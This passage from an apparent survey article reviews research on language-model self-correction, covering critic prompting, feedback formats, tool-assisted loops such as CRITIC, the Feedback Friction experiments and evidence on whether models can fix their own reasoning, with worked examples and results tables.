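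One set of weights produces the draft, the feedback and the revision, so the roles can differ only in the text that the model continues and in how the system picks tokens. The difference in text is significant because the generator writes each line before the later ones exist, whereas the critic receives the whole draft and may find that the third line of a solution contradicts the eighth.

The wording of the prompt can change the verdict. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, describe a multiple-choice question about where to find a snake in tall grass. The model correctly answers "field". When asked to find problems with this answer, it notes that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When asked to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

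The order of the critic's output also matters, because reasons written after the verdict cannot affect it. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92 to 76.00 percent when the verdict came first and to 76.49 percent when the reasons came first. The higher accuracy with reasons first fits the argument, but differences this small are weak evidence.

As for sampling, suppose that a model approves a draft with probability α at temperature 1. At temperature T it approves with probability

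α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

With α = 0.7, the critic approves the draft 70 percent of the time at T = 1 and about 84 percent at T = 0.5, and the rate approaches 100 percent as T approaches zero. Liu and colleagues recommend temperature zero for this reason. They found that higher temperatures harmed self-correction in GPT-3.5, though GPT-4 was less sensitive. But a low temperature only makes the verdict more consistent and gives the critic no new information, so if the draft is wrong and α is still 0.7, a critic at temperature zero approves it every time.

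### Whether judging is easier than writing

The usual reason given for expecting a model to find its own errors is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a search, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument about chains of deductions. A generator has to discover a valid sequence of steps from the premises to the conclusion, while a verifier only has to check whether a given sequence is valid.

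*Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this for difficult mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators judged the same steps. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the difference means that each model flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

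The argument is weaker for facts. If a model gives the wrong year for a battle, the answer may contain no steps to check, and the check draws on the same stored knowledge as the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that self-correction methods assume models are better at verifying answers than generating them, an assumption that is fragile when the verifier is imperfect. It cites a test in which Qwen-2 models showed no such advantage on a set of factual questions, but disputes that this is true of facts in general.

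The main objection to self-judgement is that a model has the same blind spots when it critiques an answer as when it wrote it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem circularity: when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing. But a model might also have the knowledge and fail to apply it to its own text. Researchers can test for this by presenting the same error in two ways.

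Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user states that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objects. When the same statement stands in the model's own reply, the model simply ends its turn. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 percent of cases when the error is the user's, and in 28 percent when it is its own, has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models must often have had the knowledge they needed.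 Tsui traces the problem to training data in which writers almost never make a mistake and then correct it. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many containing corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent.

These figures apply to errors that Tsui inserted. When models saw their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. This is what one would expect if many of those errors come from gaps in ability.

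The two conditions differ in more than authorship, because a model is expected to respond to a user's message but not to its own finished reply. Self-Refine pastes the draft into a new prompt and asks for comments, which is closer to the condition in which Tsui's models did well. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models rate their own code as more correct when it appears in their own turn of the conversation, but not when the prompt only states that they wrote it.

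Whether a model wrote the draft itself seems to matter less once someone else has found the fault. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) collected 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as writing everything in capitals, and offered models an edit that a program had confirmed as a fix. Models rejected the fix 15.3 percent of the time when they had written the draft and 20.4 percent when another model had. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to exclude a modest effect. The study also tested whether models accept a correction, which is easier than finding the error unaided.

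### Checking inside a single answer

Reasoning models do much of this without separate prompts, and in Tsui's tests they had little or no blind spot.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured the ability directly. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a second model inserted an error, for instance by turning 1.5 into 15 or multiplication into division. The first model then continued as if the text were its own. In a parallel test, it continued from a faulty opening that another model had written. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

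| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

Llama had no special training as a reasoning model, but it still recovered in many cases. In one problem, where overtime pays 1.2 times the normal rate, the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama calculates the wrong overtime rate, then cites the 1.2 given in the problem and corrects the error. QwQ's sharp drop in performance on openings written by other models suggests that its self-checking depends on a familiar style of writing. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step typically lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percent, although the largest model tested was unaffected.

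Style also mattered in a later experiment. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of nine models in seven ways, including inserting false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, though the researchers used only problems that all nine could already solve. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait", became more frequent just after a disturbance. But when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, keeping its content but removing its hesitant tone, expressions of doubt fell from about 15 percent of sentences to about 7 percent. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the insertion of errors.

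According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on a test of logical reading.

A model may correct an error without writing a critique, so whether a single answer still contains a critic and a refiner depends on what counts as a role. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. Three smaller versions of R1 rarely corrected the error in writing. Yet in 55 to 78 percent of school problems, their visible reasoning ended in a wrong answer but their final answer was right. In one case, the reasoning ended with 20 dollars, but the final answer was the correct 18.

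To find the cause, the researchers compared the models' internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) in answers that had recovered from an error with those in ordinary correct answers. Adding the average difference to the activations made the models better at detecting errors, and subtracting it made them worse. An experimenter with access to the network, at least, can therefore isolate something like a critic, but it produces no written feedback f that a person could read or pass to another refiner.

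It also does little about the errors models make on their own. When the models' own reasoning on the school problems reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only about 5 to 11 percent of the time, judging by Phan and colleagues' figures. An inserted arithmetic error is probably easier to notice than a mistake plausible enough for the model to have written it.

An experimenter without access to the activations can still switch models partway through an answer. Von Recum and colleagues disturbed the reasoning of a very small model and had QwQ finish it, which QwQ did correctly on 97.1 percent of problems. When the small model took over from QwQ, it was correct on 67.1 percent. The result depended almost entirely on which model finished the answer, but that model had to both notice the disturbance and repair the reasoning, so the swap replaced the critic and the refiner together.

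## What the feedback contains: scores, verdicts and written critiques

The internal critic that Phan and colleagues isolated produces no message for another model to read. A separate critic must send one, because the refiner has no other access to the critic's judgement. The set F contains every message the critic can send. Pan and colleagues divide feedback into scalar values and natural language, but critics also send locations, lists of scores and test reports.

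An invented problem shows the differences. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells three quarters of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill? A model drafts this solution:

1. 6 × 8 = 48 rolls in total.
2. 48 × 3/4 = 36 rolls sold.
3. 36 rolls go into bags.
4. 36 ÷ 4 = 9 bags.

The right answer is 3, because 12 rolls remain unsold. Every calculation in the draft is correct, but step 3 bags the rolls the baker has already sold.

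| Format | The set F | Feedback on this draft | What the refiner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | {0, 1} | 0 | The answer 9 is wrong. |
| Score | numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | The critic rates the draft poorly. |
| Scores on several aspects | lists of such numbers | set-up 0.2, arithmetic 1.0, clarity 0.9 | The calculations are fine and the set-up is not. |
| Location of the first error | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, with 0 for "no error" | 3 | Steps 1 and 2 can stay. |
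| Written critique | texts | "Step 3 bags the rolls that were sold. Bag the other 48 − 36." | What is wrong, where, and how to fix it. |
| Structured report | records with fixed fields | check: sold + bagged = baked; expected 48; found 72 | Which requirement the draft breaks, and by how much. |

A failed program test has the same form as the last row, with an input, the expected output and the actual output. The report on the rolls is exact, but the draft uses 36 for both the rolls sold and the rolls bagged, so the refiner has to work out which use is wrong.

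The formats also differ in how much information they can carry. A verdict carries at most one bit. The location, which has five possible values here, carries up to about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries up to about 6.7 bits (log₂ 101). But the location is more useful than the score for repairing the draft, since a refiner would do the same thing for a score of 30 as for 35.

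The value of a message also depends on the task. On a yes-or-no question, the verdict "wrong" reveals the right answer. On a question with four options, it rules out one of them, so a model that keeps track of its attempts needs at most three rejections to find the answer. For the rolls, it rules out only the number 9.

### What a number can do

A score can rank drafts, guide a search, stop the loop or serve as a reward in training. For example, Pan and colleagues describe a stochastic beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at a time, choosing them at random with a preference for high scores.

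These uses place different demands on the critic. To rank drafts, it only has to put them in the right order. Suppose the critic gives 0.3 to the draft above and 0.8 to another draft whose answer is 3 bags. If a lenient critic adds 0.5 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a loop that stops at 0.7 now accepts the wrong draft, whose score has risen from 0.3 to 0.8. Training can still work with a constant error like this if each score is compared with the average of a group, as Xie and colleagues do when they train their critic. But it won't work if the score measures the wrong thing, because the model will learn to produce whatever the score rewards.

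A score can also trigger a rewrite without being shown to the refiner. Ramji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback*, built such a loop for answering questions about a document. A proxy metric is a quantity a program can compute that stands in for a quality it cannot measure directly. The researchers wanted answers that were specific, faithful to the document and relevant to the conversation. Three of their metrics count the words an answer shares with the document or the conversation, and a fourth comes from a model that checks factual consistency.

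The model writes several drafts, and the system keeps the one that comes first on the most metrics. If this draft passes the threshold for every metric, the system returns it. Otherwise the model rewrites it once for each quality, using worked examples of, say, a vague answer followed by a more specific one. The metrics pick the best rewrite, which replaces the current draft only if

Σ wᵢ × 1[mᵢ(new draft) ≥ mᵢ(current draft)] > λ

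Here mᵢ is a metric, wᵢ is its weight, λ is a threshold, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The rule depends only on which metrics held steady or rose, not on how much they changed. With three metrics, equal weights of 1/3 and λ = 0.5, tiny gains on two metrics outweigh a large drop on the third.

The results show that a loop that follows proxies can move answers away from the human references. On QuAC, a set of questions with short answers, two models were each tested with three choices of metrics. In all six cases the final answers overlapped less with the reference answers than the first drafts did, as measured by ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With all the metrics in use, FLAN-T5-XXL's score fell from 38.20 to 35.85, while one measure of agreement with the document rose from 48.44 to 50.91. The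 revised answers may not be worse. They contain slightly more of the reference's words (41.21 percent, up from 40.78), so they probably give much the same content in more text. But the loop moved the answers towards the document because its metrics rewarded this, and the scores provided no criterion for when to stop.

### What words add, and how many to use

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tests fairly directly whether specific written feedback helps. Models translated ordinary English into signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the temperature stays below 80 degrees for the first ten minutes". In one condition, the model received feedback that could identify the faulty part of its formula, such as a wrong time interval or a missing constraint. In the other, it learned only that the formula was wrong and that it should try again. The informative feedback gave higher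 accuracy for all four models, by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points. All four gaps came from the same refinement procedure, so extra attempts cannot explain them. Madaan and colleagues found smaller gaps between specific and generic comments on most of their tasks. Naming the faulty part of a formula may help so much because a formula has few parts.

A written critique can also give the refiner information that it lacks and that a score could hardly convey, such as what a particular user wants. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025), the critic reads a narrative behind the user's question and uses it to comment on the first answer. The refiner receives these comments, the first answer and some documents from the user's profile.

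Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, found that shorter critiques were better than longer ones in translation. Seven open models translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records, and evaluators drawn from the same seven models scored the translations out of 100 and commented on them. Another model then rewrote each comment in a brief and a detailed version, and was told to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation the same.

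One German sentence said that heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the draft translated this as "more than any other single factor". The brief comment gives the score of 75, names this phrase and one other, and recommends revising both. The detailed comment also praises what the draft got right and explains how each phrase changes the meaning.

Translations revised after brief comments averaged 83.30 on xCOMET, an automatic score for translation quality, while those revised after detailed comments averaged 80.67. Brief comments led to better scores in all 42 combinations of model and translation direction. But the first drafts averaged 83.46 on the full set of sentences, so the advantage of brief comments was mainly that they lowered the score less. On a smaller sample, a second pass with no feedback raised the score by 0.39.

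The size of the gap is uncertain, because rewriting a comment does harm by itself. When the rewriting model kept a comment almost word for word, the revisions still scored 1.87 points lower than those based on the original comment. Liu and colleagues also checked 84 rewrites, and only 70 preserved the original judgement by a strict standard. When evaluators wrote brief or detailed comments directly, the advantage of the brief ones shrank to 1.15 points, though this test used a different mix of models and languages. Length itself doesn't seem to explain the result, since within each version longer comments worked about as well as shorter ones. A long comment may give the refiner too many things to change, including phrases the evaluator mentioned only to praise.

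### Turning a verdict into advice

When the feedback is a reliable verdict with no explanation, a model can write the explanation. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, an evaluator first judges the attempt. The model then writes a short reflection on what went wrong, keeps it in memory and reads it before the next attempt. Pan and colleagues list Reflexion's learning method as reinforcement learning, but they also class it as post-hoc correction, which leaves the weights unchanged. The reflection in the prompt replaces the weight update used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

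If the evaluator rejects the answer of 9 bags, its verdict does not show where the error is, so the model has to work that out from the problem and its own draft. It may correctly conclude that it bagged the rolls the baker had sold, or it may wrongly conclude that three quarters of 48 is 32. The verdict was right in both cases, but the second reflection would spoil a correct step. Turning a verdict into words therefore adds advice but no evidence, unless the writer has another source to consult.

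*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents Detect, Critique, Refine, a method for correcting factual errors in summaries of a document. A small model called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the document and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts every sentence, the summary stays as it is. For each rejected sentence, a critic writes a comment that identifies the faulty words, explains the error and suggests a fix. The refiner then receives all the comments together and makes the smallest edits it can.

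To measure what the comments contribute, Wadhwa and colleagues kept the detector and removed the critic. The refiner then received only a general instruction to improve the factual consistency of any summary that the detector had rejected. These are the percentages of all summaries that scored higher for factual consistency after revision, on two datasets:

| Critic and refiner | MediaSum, verdict only | MediaSum, with comments | UltraChat, verdict only | UltraChat, with comments |
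|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 7 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 9 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 21 | 19 | 18 |

Comments helped the smaller models but made hardly any difference to GPT-4, presumably because it could find the faulty words once told that there were some. With comments, Llama 2 made 9 percent of the UltraChat summaries worse and improved 7 percent. Another measure, based on MiniCheck's judgements, favours comments for GPT-4 too, with a gain on UltraChat of 22.8 with comments and 5.5 without. However, this measure may overstate the improvement, because the loop also uses MiniCheck to choose what to fix.

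Wadhwa and colleagues also removed the detector, so that the critic had to decide which sentences were wrong. On MediaSum, the fine-tuned Llama 3 then improved only 1 percent of summaries and left 97 percent with the same score. GPT-4 improved 25 percent, more than it did with the detector. Separating the verdict from the explanation seems to help when the critic is too weak to do both.

### Feedback Friction: three formats compared

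Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, compared a bare verdict with written advice under conditions that favoured the advice. They used nine tasks: competition mathematics from AIME 2024, MATH-500, two sets of trivia questions, two broad multiple-choice exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and five-digit multiplication in decimal and in hexadecimal. A solver model attempted each problem up to ten times. It received feedback after every wrong answer, and its prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

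The researchers varied the feedback in three ways:

- **Verdict only.** The solver learns that its answer was incorrect and that it should answer again.
- **Self-written reflection.** The solver's own model writes advice on the failed attempt.
- **A stronger model's reflection.** Another model, such as GPT-4.1 mini, writes the advice from the same prompt.

Both kinds of reflection are based on the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a full worked solution. The writer is instructed not to reveal the answer, and a program masks it if it appears anyway. For ordinary multiplication, the program also masks the intermediate products, since the solver could otherwise just add them up. All three formats are oracle feedback, because even the bare verdict comes from the answer key.

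The experiment of Igitkhanian and Arakelyan left open whether hints from a more capable writer would help. Jiang and colleagues found that they do. On the Llama models, for which they compared all three formats, accuracy after the last attempt rose from the verdict to the self-written reflection and again to the stronger model's. The table gives the gain from the stronger model's reflection over the bare verdict, in percentage points:

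| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

With the richest feedback, Llama-4-Maverick solved 22 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (73.3 percent), compared with 14 when it received only verdicts. A verdict of "incorrect" rules out just one answer, which is little help when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

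GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt. Llama-4-Maverick had ten attempts but reached only about 86 percent accuracy with only verdicts as feedback. On nearly all the questions it failed, it must have either repeated an option that its prompt listed as wrong or failed to give a usable answer. Richer feedback raised its accuracy to 96.5 percent.

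Written advice also helped a model solve problems that it rarely solved alone. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Llama-3.3 and selected the questions it answered correctly at most about one time in ten. After repeated feedback, its accuracy rose from 4.1 percent at the first attempt to 75.4 percent on 122 such trivia questions, and from 5.0 to 73.1 percent on 360 such multiplication problems.

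Even so, all the models levelled off below the accuracy that full use of the feedback would give. To estimate that accuracy, the researchers had o4-mini read the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end and sort them by cause: the solver failed to use good feedback, the feedback was wrong or unclear, or something else went wrong, such as an ambiguous question. Two people checked a sample of 50 problems per task, and their labels agreed with o4-mini's in 96 percent of cases. Failure to use good feedback accounted for between 62.8 and 100 percent of the unsolved problems, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning.

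The ceiling assumes that every failure of this first kind would have been a success. If a is the final accuracy and r is the share of the remaining failures that come from resistance, then

ceiling = a + (1 − a) × r

Suppose that a model ends at 80 percent accuracy and that r, the share of its remaining failures attributed to resistance, is 0.628. The ceiling is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.628, or about 92.6 percent. The other 7.4 points are failures attributable to the feedback or the question. On AIME 2024, o4-mini classified every failure as resistance, so the ceiling is 100 percent.

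That is a generous estimate of what feedback can do. A solver that accepts a hint but lacks the skill to carry it out may look to the classifier like one that ignores the hint. For example, Llama-4-Scout was asked for the probability that a point chosen at random in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed that the region around the centre was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2. It then received correct feedback that slanting lines bound the region. When asked, the model agreed and stated that its understanding had changed, but it then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again. It is hard to tell from the text whether the model ignored the advice or could not do the geometry.

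In another example, the question is which crop began the "Third Agricultural Revolution", also known as the Green Revolution. The same model chose wheat and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Wheat was wrong according to the answer key, but the feedback could not name the right crop, so it described it only as a cereal that breeders targeted early on for higher yields. The model chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback, but the hint describes wheat rather well. Masking the answer can make a hint too vague to use, and the repeated error is then due to the feedback rather than the model's resistance to it.

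None of the three properties tested predicted these failures: the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its first answer, the popularity of the subject (measured by visits to its Wikipedia page), or the number of reasoning steps. Different models mostly failed on different problems. Of the 141 multiplications that at least one of the three Llama models failed on, only one was missed by all three.

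Semantic entropy did predict resistance. To compute it, an experimenter samples many answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If every sample gives 9 bags, H is zero. If half give 9 and half give 3, H is log 2, or about 0.69. Low entropy means that the model keeps arriving at the same answer, and Jiang and colleagues found that such answers tend to survive correction. The link makes sense for a verdict, because a model that produces only one answer has no alternative ready. It is more troubling for written advice, which is supposed to supply the alternative.

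Raising the temperature with each attempt, to make the answers more varied, barely helped. Adding a filter worked better. The filter drew 25 answers, removed any that the solver had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This automated the elimination that the models had failed to do from their prompts. Accuracy was still below the ceiling.

### Feedback about the task instead of the draft

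The formats so far all describe the draft, but *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes feedback that describes the task. In its method, Self-Thought, the model reads the task and its first answer, then writes a structured summary of the known quantities, the constraints and the general type of problem. It revises its answer with this summary in the prompt. For the rolls, the summary might list 6 trays, 8 rolls per tray, a share sold of 3/4 and bags of 4, with the constraint that the rolls sold and the rolls bagged add up to the rolls baked. The summary does not mention step 3, but a revised answer that meets the constraint can't have 36 rolls in bags.

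Wan and colleagues tested one round of revision on five tasks: two years of AIME problems, sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They compared Self-Thought with several methods that criticise the answer. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent:

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Self-Thought |
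|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 23 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 34 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 55 | 72 |

The gains are much smaller for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which may already work out the structure of a problem before they answer. The gains also vary by task. GPT-4o-mini went from 38.8 to 87.8 percent on the Game of 24 but only from 30.7 to 33.3 percent on the chess problems. Wan and colleagues report an improvement of 199.85 percent on AIME 2025, which means solving 6 of the 30 problems instead of 2.

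On the Game of 24, Self-Refine changed 11 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers from wrong to right and 24 percent from right to wrong. Self-Thought changed 51 percent from wrong to right and 2 percent from right to wrong. Self-Thought gives the refiner a summary of the task, which doesn't criticize the draft, so the refiner has less reason to abandon a correct answer.

It is debatable whether this is feedback. The model writes the summary from x and y₀, as a critic would, but most of the content could come from x alone, so the model could have written it before its first answer. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, the fair comparison is with a first answer whose prompt already includes the summary. A gain over a first answer written without it may only show that planning helps.

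The summary has one practical advantage over a critique. Because it describes the task, it stays valid for every later draft, whichever model writes it, while a critique goes out of date as soon as the refiner changes the draft. Wan and colleagues used this advantage by giving smaller models a larger model's summaries alongside their own. Average accuracy rose by about 155 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and about 121 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. For the smaller model, the larger model's summaries are external feedback, and they include part of the larger model's work on the problem.

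## The critic: where feedback comes from and whether it finds the errors

In the comment "Step 3 bags the rolls that were sold. Bag the other 48 − 36", the critic detected an error, located the faulty step, explained what was wrong with it and proposed a repair. A critic can succeed at one of these four tasks and fail at the next. For example, solving the problem from scratch and getting 3 bags shows that 9 is wrong, but not which step is faulty.

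For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, researchers at OpenAI trained each model on several tasks together. In one example, a story about a king takes place in the video game Minecraft, but the draft summary of its setting describes a medieval kingdom. In the detection task, the model says whether the draft has a flaw. In the critique task, it describes the flaw, which here is that the summary should mention the video game. In another task, it judges whether a given critique is valid and helpful. The researchers also used addition problems, such as 505,579 + 900,050 with the draft answer 1,505,629. The right critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, which locates and corrects the error but doesn't explain how it arose.

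A critic can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct draft, or miss an error by accepting a wrong one. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects, and the miss rate is the share of wrong drafts that it accepts.

A critic's objections deserve less trust when the generator is better, even if the critic's error rates stay the same. Suppose a critic has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent. If 50 of 100 drafts are wrong, it objects to 40 wrong drafts and 5 right ones. If only 10 are wrong, it objects to 8 wrong drafts and 9 right ones, so most of its objections are mistaken.

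A false alarm does not always spoil the answer, because the refiner may ignore it. The false-alarm rate therefore differs from the corruption rate v, the share of right answers that a round of revision makes wrong.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a critic that objected to every draft would detect every error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detection, localisation and correction separately, and reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82 percent of its errors and a Claude model only 10 percent. Yet both corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Claude's result suggests that a model can repair an answer it would not have flagged. The paper attributes DeepSeek's lower rate to stronger models making deeper errors, which resist correction. This is plausible, because a strong model solves the easier problems and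 its remaining errors come from the harder ones.

### What each source can add

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, lists five automatic sources of feedback: the model itself, other trained models, fixed rules, stored knowledge and tools. A source's ability to find errors depends on whether it has something the generator lacked when writing the draft.

| Source | What it can add | Where it tends to fail |
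|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | a reading of the finished draft | gaps in its own knowledge |
| Another model | different knowledge and habits | drafts that are better than its own would be |
| A trained critic | practice at judging drafts | anything its training failed to reward |
| Documents or a search engine | facts from outside | poor queries and irrelevant pages |
| Tests, rules and calculators | an exact result | faults that nobody wrote a check for |

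Xie and colleagues compared several of these sources on CodeContests, a collection of competition programming problems. The same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote and revised the programs in every condition. All figures are percentages of all problems:

| Feedback for one revision | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.88 | – | – |
| The model's own critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
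| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| The model's own critique after reading the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| A trained critic without test results | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Raw test results were little better as feedback than the model's own assessment. They show that a program fails on some input, but the refiner still has to work out why. When the model first wrote a critique based on the results, it made more repairs and broke no working programs. The trained critic reached the same total without running any code, although its training had relied heavily on test results.

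### How CRITIC uses tools

In the best-known loop with tools, the model decides what to check and a tool supplies the evidence. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, set it up as follows:

1. The model writes a first answer, y₀.
2. A prompt with worked examples asks the model what the problem with the answer is. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a search query. The system runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The requests, results and comments together form the critique fₜ.
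3. If the critique indicates that the answer is correct, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer from the task, the current answer and the critique, and the cycle returns to step 2 until the rounds run out.

For factual questions, the tool is Google search, which the model may use up to seven times. Each search returns up to 400 characters from the top page. The system allows three corrections and stops early if the answer stays the same for two in a row. For mathematics, the model writes a program, and a Python interpreter returns either the program's result or an error message, such as one about an undefined variable. For the third task, continuing a text without offensive language, the tool is Perspective API, a service that scores texts for toxicity. The system turns the highest score into a sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", and stops once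 overall toxicity falls below 10%.

These are the results for ChatGPT. AmbigNQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions, scored by F1, which here measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer's. The last row gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is more than 50 percent toxic, so lower is better.

| Task | First draft | Loop without the tool | Loop with the tool |
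|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K, % solved | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Toxicity, % | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial. Their evidence is strong for search but weaker for the interpreter, since ChatGPT gained 5.7 points on GSM8K with it and 4.5 without it. An interpreter catches programs that crash, but a program that runs and prints 37.50 gives little sign that the answer should be 75. With an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, accuracy on another set of word problems fell from 84.0 to 80.7 percent whether or not the interpreter was available. The drop in toxicity is large, but the same service provided the feedback and graded the results, so the loop was directly optimizing the score used to evaluate it.

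Letting only the critic search may make the comparison unfair, because the generator could also have searched before answering. Gou and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write first answers with ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with searches, and then ran CRITIC on them. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 52.0 to 60.4 percent on AmbigNQ and from 63.7 to 75.5 percent on TriviaQA, but fell from 39.1 to 37.9 percent on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, the loop may have mostly undone damage from the first round of searches, since ChatGPT had scored 72.9 percent without searching.

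### The dispute over reasoning

Several papers from 2023 reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues reran those papers' methods on the same kinds of test, with and without the answer key. They used three prompts, which asked the model to answer the question, review the answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. The models went through at most two rounds.

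The tests were GSM8K, the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA without access to documents. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 a random sample of 200 from each. HotpotQA had 100 questions for both models. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
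|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Some of the drops involve few questions. GPT-4 answered 13 fewer of 200 questions correctly on GSM8K and 6 fewer of 100 on HotpotQA.

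GPT-3.5's rise to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA requires hardly any ability to correct errors. The questions have five options, and the model's first choice was wrong 24.2 percent of the time. Guessing at random among the other four would have corrected a quarter of those answers, adding about 6 points. A second guess among the remaining three would have added another 6. Blind guessing would therefore have reached about 87.9 percent, as long as the loop used the answer key to stop after each right answer.

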